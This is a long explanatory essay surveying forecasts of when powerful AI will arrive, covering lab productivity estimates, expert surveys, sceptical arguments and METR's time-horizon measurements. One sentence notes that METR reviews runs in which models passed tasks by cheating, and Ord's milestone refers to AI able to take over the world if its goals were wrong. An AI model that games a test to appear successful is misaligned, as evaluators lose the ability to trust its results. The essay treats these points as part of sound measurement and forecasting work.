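Anthropic's staff said that AI made them 12 times as productive. Tadepalli had shown in his explainer that a figure of 7 would be enough to speed up overall progress by about 1.6 times, but he now finds even 7 hard to believe. In Greenblatt's model, a company whose researchers each worked seven times as fast would rather lose 98% of them, or 91% of its experimental computing power, than give up its best AI. The 98% figure fits a rule under which a team's output rises with the square root of its size. Keeping one researcher in 50 would divide output by √50, or about 7, and the sevenfold speed would make up for that loss.

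OpenAI put a similar choice to its own researchers. To use the newest models instead of the older GPT-5.2, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computing power. The same square-root rule turns the first answer into a speed-up of

√(1 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 1.3,

and Tadepalli gets about the same from the second. With an uplift of that size, the model predicts that overall progress would be only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks the real effect is larger, though not by much. He suspects that people who report huge gains are generalising from their best days, and that nobody who says "12 times" would say "1,100% more".

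The OpenAI survey tests the larger claims better than another opinion poll would, because it asked people what they would give up. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the answers leave out whatever help it gave. They also come from a different company. Tadepalli's two explanations together also fall short of METR's central estimate, which is that progress has roughly doubled. If they simply multiply, they account for a speedup of just under 1.4 times (1.24 × 1.12). That is within METR's range of uncertainty, 1.3 to 3, but explaining a full doubling would take either much more growth in experimental computing power or a larger contribution from AI than the OpenAI answers suggest.

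Tadepalli finds further evidence in Google DeepMind's recovery. The research firm SemiAnalysis had argued that DeepMind was no longer among the leading developers, and Tadepalli had believed that OpenAI and Anthropic would stay ahead because they had better models to do research with. Then DeepMind released Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, which did very well on benchmarks. DeepMind's results on automating research looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI's help with research decided who was ahead, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind.

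DeepMind's return is weak evidence on this point, as Tadepalli partly accepts. Anthropic and OpenAI may still have better models that they haven't released. Google has a great deal of computing power, and Pichai says AI already helps it train models faster, so DeepMind could have caught up with the help of AI. DeepMind's return does count against the idea that whoever automates research first will soon be impossible to catch. Tadepalli's remaining argument, that people changed their forecasts too readily after METR's report, is about how they weighed the evidence.

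### Ord's case for a slowdown

Ord expected progress to slow well before METR's report came out. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), a February exchange about his essays on AI and computing power, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His reasoning starts with reinforcement learning, which companies use to train models on tasks with checkable answers. It was still a fairly small part of the cost of training, so companies could expand it quickly. Ord estimated that they could expand it roughly tenfold before it used as much computing power as pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that.

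The second tenfold increase in reinforcement learning costs far more than the first. If pre-training costs 10 units and reinforcement learning costs 1, the first increase raises the total from 11 to 20, which is less than double. The second raises it from 20 to 110, which is five and a half times as much. After that, companies can no longer get a large increase in reinforcement learning for a modest increase in the total bill.

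Models also do better when they spend longer thinking about each task, but the cost of running them rises steeply, which benchmarks that ignore cost don't show. The supply of human writing is also limited, because each year's new books and papers add little to what companies have already collected. Ord thought that adding computing power might contribute about half as much to future progress as it had in the past, though he allowed that someone might find a new way to use it.

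Ord's near-term forecast looks doubtful. He expected progress to slow slightly in 2026, but METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. However, METR used well-specified tests, and Ord had warned in the same thread that such tests now overstate progress on other tasks, because reinforcement learning helps mainly with tasks that companies can check and care about. His larger forecast is about 2027 and later.

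Ord doesn't expect AI's contribution to research to make up for the slowdown, although he considers an intelligence explosion credible. Writing code may not be what holds researchers back. They also have to decide which experiments matter and invent new designs, and he thinks current systems haven't shown they can do this. Even if AI could do everything a human researcher does, the problems might get harder fast enough for progress to level off.

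Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, disagrees about how much of this creativity AI research needs. Mathematicians value new theories as well as solved problems, but an AI company mostly wants to know which training recipe works, so it gains more from a system that tirelessly tries combinations of known ideas. His example is the transformer. Researchers had identified its main ingredient before 2017, and a friend of his at an AI company argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier. One example can't show how likely the next large advance is to be of this kind, and Ord's examples of rare creative ideas, such as building AI out of neural networks in the first place, come from much earlier in the field's history.

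Reliability is another reason to expect later dates. A model may do a job once in a demonstration years before anyone can leave it to do the job unsupervised. If a job has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes the job without a mistake only 37% of the time. To reach 90%, it has to make a tenth as many errors at each step. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI and led Tesla's work on autonomous driving, told Patel in October 2025 that self-driving cars were still "nowhere near done", with few on the road and people helping them remotely. Ord said in July that he still expected at least one blatant error per hour of conversation with the best models. When a model can check its own work, it will catch some of these errors, so reliability should come sooner in coding than in jobs where mistakes take months to show.

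### The dates

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Toby Ord | March 2026, same median in July | AI able to take over the world if its goals were wrong, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
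| Metaculus community | July 2026 | First general AI system, robotic abilities included | October 2032 |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | About ten years away |
| Demis Hassabis | Cited in April 2025 | AGI | Within five years |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Before his change of mind | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | Median 2032 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly 2027 |
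| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Alexander's milestone is easier than powerful AI, because a system could do most office jobs without outdoing the best people in each field. He separately forecasts the wait between the two, giving a 25% chance that it lasts less than a year, 50% less than four years and 75% less than ten. Adding the four-year median to 2034 gives about 2038, although medians don't strictly add up this way. He expects an even longer wait, with a median of ten years, before AI actually does half of all knowledge-work jobs, so in most of the futures he imagines, AI surpasses the best people before it reaches that point.

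Alexander wrote this before METR's report. He also explains on Astral Codex Ten that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and to Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's. Lifland has since moved his median for a SAR from about 2030 to 2027. If Alexander still defers to Lifland, his own median should now be earlier than 2034.

Ord's distribution, set out in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, is the broadest in the table. He argued that a wide spread is the right response when well-informed people disagree this much, and he can't rule out transformative AI within months. On Metaculus, the average crowd forecast went from about 50 years away to about five within five years. The October 2032 date comes from the site's list of AGI questions as of 26 July 2026, so it too predates METR's report.

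Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is at the early end of this group. His five years end in 2030 if counted from the publication of *AI 2027* in April 2025. Karpathy's ten years would end around 2035. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, agreed with much of Karpathy's interview. He expects AI to keep improving and the industry to make money, but doesn't think human-level intelligence is close.

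Only Patel and Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave their latest forecasts after METR's report, and both had moved to earlier dates. At the start of 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he thought AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months. Erdil's median for automating all remote work had been 2045, according to Forethought. He now gives 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Erdil gave a chance of around 20% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. They agreed that this wasn't a huge difference, and that even Erdil's figure was high enough for society to need a plan.

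## The view that it will take decades

Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is close to the date AI researchers give for machines doing every task, and almost 60 years earlier than the date they give for machines doing every job. Both dates come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which introduced the HLMI milestone. Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run the survey four times since 2016 and published the latest results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The researchers answered in December 2024, before Anthropic released Claude Code, so their forecasts were already 21 months old at publication.

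### Who answers, and how the answers become one date

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at the leading venues for AI research. For the latest round it emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Such a low response rate could bias the results if people excited by the subject are more likely to answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 round, found that most groups responded at similar rates, but this doesn't rule out a difference in enthusiasm between those who answered and those who didn't. A commenter under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* reasonably argues that a skewed sample distorts comparisons between questions less than it distorts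 the individual answers.

The survey probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at these venues. Including more of them would probably give earlier dates.

AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the years by which HLMI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. It asks the other half for the probability that HLMI will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023 it fitted a curve called a gamma distribution to each of 1,714 answers and averaged the curves, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains. The averaged curve reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2047.

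A typical researcher may not think the odds are even in that year. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, although two of the three think HLMI will probably take longer. The dates also depend on the choice of curve. A gamma distribution always rises to 100% eventually, so a belief that HLMI may never arrive becomes a belief that it may arrive very late. For people who gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years, everything after the fortieth year is extrapolation. The dates around 2100 in the table's last column are therefore much less reliable than those in the 2040s.

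| Answers given in | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2116 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

(For HLMI in 2022, Portfolio gives 2059 and AI Impacts' own summary of the 2023 survey gives 2060. The 2016 figure for occupations is a median answer of 100 years, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), so AI Impacts didn't calculate it from an average curve.)

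In eight years, researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) went from 45 years away to 18. The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. This trend doesn't imply that the next survey will give an earlier date again, because researchers who expect to move their forecasts earlier already have a reason to do so now.

### Tasks and occupations

Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date in each row of the table should be no later than the first. But in the latest survey it is 56 years later, compared with 69 years in 2023 and about 104 in 2022.

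Different beliefs can't explain the gap between the two groups' answers, because AI Impacts assigned people to the questions at random. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey aren't sure of the cause but think that the definitions and the way they put the questions may contribute. The order of the questions is one plausible influence. People in the occupations group first estimated dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then for a job they expected to be among the last to go, so they had a hard case in mind when they reached the question about all occupations. The people who estimated a date for "every task" had no such example and may have pictured an average task.

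80,000 Hours suggests that some respondents imagined people continuing to work in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even after machines could do everything better. If so, they considered factors that the HLMI question excludes. Respondents were supposed to ignore the advantage of being human in roles such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt.

Other answers are also inconsistent. The median respondent in 2023 gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and 10% by 2043. Yet the average curve for HLMI, which includes everything an AI researcher does, reached 10% by 2027. Comparing a median with an average may explain some of the gap. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi objected that respondents gave only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people within two years of HLMI. He thinks a machine that beat people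 at everything would be vastly better from the start. The respondents' answer is easier to defend, since a machine can be better at everything without being vastly better.

The respondents answered at least some questions carefully. AI Impacts asked about the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad in four different ways, and the median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other, according to its *FAQ*. Wording seems to matter far more for questions about when machines will replace human work.

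Even the abbreviation HLMI has had two meanings. The 2019 survey of 296 researchers in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used a "human-level" version, which required machines, collectively, to be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks. This milestone should arrive earlier than the one in the AI Impacts surveys, because "almost" leaves out the hardest tasks and "collectively" allows thousands of specialised machines to share the work.

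### The LEAP panel

In the early waves of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the experts included 68 economists, most of them professors, and 119 people who worked on AI policy. The institute also surveyed 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It asked about AGI in the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, half a year before METR's report on Anthropic.

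LEAP's definition is demanding mainly because AI has to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation, so a single exception is enough to delay the date. If there were 500 such occupations and each had an independent 99.9% chance of meeting the standard by a certain year, the chance that all of them would meet it is only 61%. Real occupations aren't independent, so the effect is smaller, but it helps explain why LEAP's date is so much later than the 2034 that Scott Alexander gives for AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The question also requires more than half of the panelists to agree that AGI exists, which could take some time.

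The median expert's conditional dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%. They assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the same expert thought 80% likely, so they leave out the slowest futures. Multiplying by 80% gives the overall chances:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

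The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, halfway between the last two rows. That is about seven years later than the headline date. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a conditional date of 2047, so the superforecasters' overall median must be later than 2047.

LEAP's date of 2057 is 15 years later than the latest HLMI date, even though LEAP's AGI doesn't have to do physical work and is allowed to cost five times as much as a person. The panelists may be more cautious than people who publish on machine learning. But some of the difference could again come from wording, because LEAP's question is about occupations and its date falls between the AI Impacts dates for tasks and for occupations.

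No single date represents the panel well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each person's own uncertainty. Even so, the great majority of the forecasts were for much less progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting.

Superforecasters gave AGI lower odds in an earlier tournament. In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks and trying to persuade one another, according to an account that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. 80,000 Hours reports that 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the Metaculus definition. LEAP's superforecasters now give about 40% by 2047, though the definitions differ. The older forecast predates ChatGPT and is now mostly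 of historical interest.

### Whether language models are the wrong design

Surveys collect many late dates but few detailed arguments for them. The best-known technical argument comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. He thinks that language models can't reach human-level intelligence however large they become, because text contains too little of what people know about the world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two million bytes a second, the child has taken in

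16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes,

which is about as much as all the text used to train the largest language models. Most of what the child learns from it, such as how objects fall and what happens when you push them, is rarely written down. LeCun wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions, and then use those predictions to plan.

LeCun also argues that a model which writes one word at a time will tend to drift from the right answer as its errors accumulate. The arithmetic is the same as for the 100-step job in the previous section, and it likewise leaves out a model's ability to notice and correct its mistakes. His argument about data is harder to answer, but people born blind receive almost none of this visual data and are no less intelligent. LeCun could reply that they learn about the physical world through touch and movement.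 But then the kind of data matters more than the quantity, and nobody knows how much of that kind a machine needs to do research or run a company.

Even if LeCun is right that AI needs a new design, finding it may not take decades. Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, and the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% thought AGI already existed or would within five years. At least 18% must have given both answers. The survey was small and its AGI only had to match a well-trained person, so its dates are weak evidence about when powerful AI will arrive. But plenty of researchers evidently don't think that needing a breakthrough means a long wait. 80,000 Hours notes that even many sceptics now concede AGI could arrive within 20 years.

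Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of neural networks since the 1990s, puts more weight on reliability. He argues that these systems learn statistical patterns without learning the underlying rules, so they can do well on familiar problems and then fail on a slightly unusual one. Their false statements also sound as confident as their true ones. He thinks more data and more chips make failures rarer and change where they occur, but don't eliminate them, and that a business can't hand over important work to a system whose failures it can't predict. He proposes combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, like those in algebra or ordinary computer programs.

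Developers have already moved some way towards this. Current systems write and run programs, search databases and use software that checks mathematical proofs. Marcus can fairly say that this supports his diagnosis, but it weakens the case for a late date, because the companies found the missing parts without starting again. Mathematics should have been especially difficult for an unreliable system, because one wrong step ruins a proof. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd recalls that Marcus dismissed Eric Schmidt's optimistic forecast about AI mathematics as "pure fantasy", and says the forecast has since largely come true. Marcus's argument is stronger for work that has no equivalent of a proof checker, such as negotiation or medical care, where an AI's mistakes may go unnoticed.

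### Slow adoption

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will take decades to spread, even if the technology keeps improving. They compare AI to electricity, which changed almost everything, but slowly. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work, and each step has its own pace. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners gave each machine its own motor and changed the layout of their factories.

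Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow AI further. Where an error could kill someone, a company has to introduce a system gradually and gather evidence from real use, as the makers of self-driving cars have done. Faster computers don't make that evidence arrive much sooner. AI also needs some knowledge that exists only inside organisations, so developers can't collect it until those organisations adopt the technology.

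LEAP's experts partly share this outlook. When the institute asked them to place AI's impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale of technologies, they gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to electricity, higher than for any other level. But they also gave a 24% chance that it would be comparable to agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans, so they thought AI as likely to exceed electricity as to match it.

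Scott Alexander accepts that adoption is difficult but thinks AI could be adopted faster than earlier technologies. He estimates that personal computers were invaluable in most jobs about 20 years before they were used in most of them, and AI has so far spread faster than the computer did by nearly every measure. His median estimate for the same gap with AI is ten years. He adds on Astral Codex Ten that the gap could be much shorter if AI became very good at organising its own adoption.

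The stronger reply is that AI research hardly depends on adoption elsewhere. An AI company can use its own models as soon as it finishes training them, without persuading a customer or a regulator. If those models can improve AI without much help from the rest of the economy, powerful AI could exist while most offices still work much as they do now. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can become that capable without learning from real use. If they are wrong, their argument applies to the later of the two dates in this debate, when enough copies are running to change things. Nor can it explain the late HLMI dates, at least if respondents followed the instruction to ignore adoption.

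### The record of failed predictions

The remaining argument is based on past forecasts rather than the technology. People have predicted human-level AI since the field began, and so far they have been wrong. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. An outsider who can't judge today's arguments might start from how often such claims have come true, an approach forecasters call the outside view.

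Laplace's rule of succession turns it into numbers. If something has failed to happen in each of n years, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it still won't have happened after m more years is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1).

If we count from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which gave the field its name, then n, the number of years without success, is 70. That makes the chance of success about 12% over the next ten years, and it doesn't reach 50% until 2097, after 71 years.

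The calculation treats 1957 and 2027 as equally good opportunities. If computing power matters, they aren't, because for most of those 70 years researchers had very little of it by today's standards. The history of disappointment also looks different over a shorter period, since Todd found that most forecasts of the past 18 months had underestimated AI's progress. But he and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or economic output so far, which is also what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

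People who forecast late dates also have reason to doubt that AI progress will speed itself up. In 2016, half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. METR's findings bear directly on that question, but the AI Impacts surveys and LEAP forecasts cited here are too old to show whether those findings have changed anyone's mind. In June 2026, Alexander still gave a 25% chance that AGI would come after 2045, partly because of the outside view and partly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

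## Do measured trends in AI capability carry over to real work?

Forecasters who start from current systems rather than the record of past predictions usually look first at METR's chart of time horizons, which shows fast and fairly steady growth in the length of software tasks that models can finish. The AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*. People disagree about how much this trend applies to ordinary work, where nobody has written the task down neatly or prepared a test for the answer.

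### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR first measures how long each task takes a person. Contractors with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt the task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The tasks in the first version took people between one second and 16 hours.

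METR then has a model attempt every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which the model passed by cheating. Next it fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The curve is logistic, and one way to write it is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. Finally, METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date, so a straight line means a constant doubling time.

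A 12-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours. Models usually finish such tasks much faster. The success rate is an average, so a model's chances vary from task to task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
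|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours | About 4 hours |

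(The first two rows come from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the next three from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies METR's data file, and the last 80% figure from Naam.)

The measured doubling time depends on the starting year. METR's 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In March, METR corrected a mistake, which lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 20%, so 89 days is probably slightly too short. Most later estimates are close to four months. In a year, a horizon grows about threefold if it doubles every seven months, eightfold if every four months, and seventeenfold if every 89 days.

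*METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay on the January figures, predicted that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027 because of the rising cost of reinforcement learning, much the same reason Ord gave.

### From hours to a working year

The simplest forecast extends the line. A person works about 167 hours in a month, so getting there from 16 hours takes

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings,

and getting to a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven. Counting from March 2026 gives these dates:

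| Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 7 months | Early 2028 | Spring 2030 |

METR's latest update allows a rough check of the three rates in the table. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented results on a new set of tasks, some far longer than before, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 1.3 doublings above 16 hours, the lower bound for Mythos Preview. At the table's three rates, horizons would reach 40 hours in July 2026, around the start of September, or around the end of the year.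 OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, which fits the four-month rate best. But the "week" is a rounded, second-hand figure, and the tasks have changed. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was above 16 hours, growth since March has been slower than this comparison suggests.

The extrapolation depends on the doubling time staying constant and on the time a task takes humans remaining a good guide to how hard it is for AI. It is also a weaker guide to jobs than "a month of work" suggests. METR's contractors were new to each task, so a work-month here means a month for a freelancer who has never seen the project, and an employee who knows the code might need much less. The month also has to be one connected piece of work, since METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

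The spring 2027 date for a horizon of one work-month assumes a four-month doubling time and requires the model to succeed only half the time. At 80% success, the horizon starts at about four hours and reaches a work-month in January 2028. Kokotajlo thinks an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one year at 80% success. The same calculation puts that in March 2029, so his earlier dates depend on the doubling time getting shorter.

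### Noise at the top of the scale

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used until the autumn. To locate a model's horizon, it needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't, and it was running out of tasks that the newest models couldn't do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that METR has few very long tasks and has often guessed how long people would need for them. The interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to about 60 hours, or three and a half doublings, which is 14 months of progress if each doubling takes four months. Lee reports that METR's David Rein said on Twitter, "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". METR didn't regard its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as robust either.

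A large jump in the 50% horizon can be misleading, as the 80% horizons show. Opus 4.6 doubled GPT-5.2's 50% horizon within about two months, which Lee thinks contributed a lot to the impression that progress was accelerating. But its 80% horizon was only four minutes longer than GPT-5.2's. It was better at long tasks but not much more reliable at short ones. Taken literally, its success curve would give a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, though METR says it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, to measure reliability at that level.

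Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. Most of its contractors went to highly ranked universities. If they are twice as fast as typical professionals on every task, all the measured horizons are half as long as they should be, but the doubling time is unaffected. An error that grows with task length would matter more because it would change the doubling time. The most likely source of such an error is the guessed times for the longest tasks.

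*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) identifies a different problem with the scale. METR assumes that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian dropped this assumption, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from three-minute to 30-minute tasks with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

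This makes the recent speed-up more likely to be real. Time horizons rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 40 minutes with o1 over 21 months, mostly within the easy stretch. Opus 4.6 came 14 months after o1 and had crossed a harder stretch. Even using the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, horizons doubled every 4.7 months after o1, compared with every 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1. So progress on METR's kind of task probably did accelerate after 2024.

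### Other benchmarks

Epoch's capabilities index depends less on any one set of tasks. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index go with one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch's rate then implies a doubling time of

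12 × 5 ÷ 14 ≈ 4.3 months,

and OpenAI's implies 3.7. So the index supports a figure of about four months. It can't show whether the gains reach ordinary work, because it too is made of tests that a computer can mark. The same limit applies to METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace.

Individual benchmarks now saturate within months, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, the ARC Prize Foundation measured the best model at 0.5% in March 2026. In September, it measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7%, and at 99.9% when Astra could use OpenAI's own tools for managing its working context. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's hardest mathematics problems with checkable answers, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, though Epoch corrected the problem set in between.

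These gains are enormous, and neither test is still an example of something AI can't do. But a near-perfect score has meant little for jobs before. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018 language models had beaten people at a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks.

### Tasks that are cheap to check

Ryan Greenblatt, whose model Tadepalli used to question Anthropic's productivity figures, separates tasks that are easy to check from the rest. If Ord is right about how companies train models, AI should be furthest ahead on the easily checked ones. Nearly all of METR's original tasks were easy to check, because METR needed a computer to score them.

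Those tasks were also tidier than real work in other ways, some of which METR listed itself and Witkin repeats. None involved working with or against anyone else. Few required careful use of a limited resource, and few had serious consequences for a mistake. Performance dropped substantially when METR judged the models' work as a whole instead of only running automatic tests on it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that the models of the time couldn't reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant.

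Some evidence suggests that messier work is simply a few years behind, in which case the trend is still a good guide once a delay is added. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined benchmarks in other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential growth in time horizons, though the horizons themselves differed widely. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If one kind of task is a hundred times behind another, it needs almost seven doublings to reach the other's current level, or a little over two years at four months each. However, the data for these other fields were weaker than METR's own, and benchmarks in any field favour tasks that are easy to score.

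The November update tested judgement more directly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers mark the results. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results. The evaluation task matters more for forecasts than the philosophy task, because deciding what to measure is part of AI research and a Superhuman AI Researcher would need to do it well.

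Models can make little progress even on work that is easy to check. METR also tested them on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that scores entries by how fast they train a small language model. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that they spent roughly 16 hours on each further 1% of speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on one of the best human versions. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

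METR calls the budget at which a person and a model achieve equal improvement the "expenditure horizon". The model is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, which would buy 22 hours of human work. The difficulty in this task was finding an untried idea for a program that experts had already refined 78 times. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and newer models might do better.

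### Results from real work

AI companies have begun to publish how well agents perform for their own staff. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

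After allowing for impossible tasks and faulty tools, Naam calculated from such data that 80% horizons were about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Benchmark scores would have predicted horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap was foreseeable, because METR's contractors lack context and forecasters already thought that experts in a project might do the same tasks up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

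If the gap stayed constant at 33-fold, it would delay the forecast by five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. AI would then reach 80% success on tasks that take a person a month of work around September 2029 instead of January 2028. That would be a serious correction to the earliest forecasts but would not change the general picture. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied.

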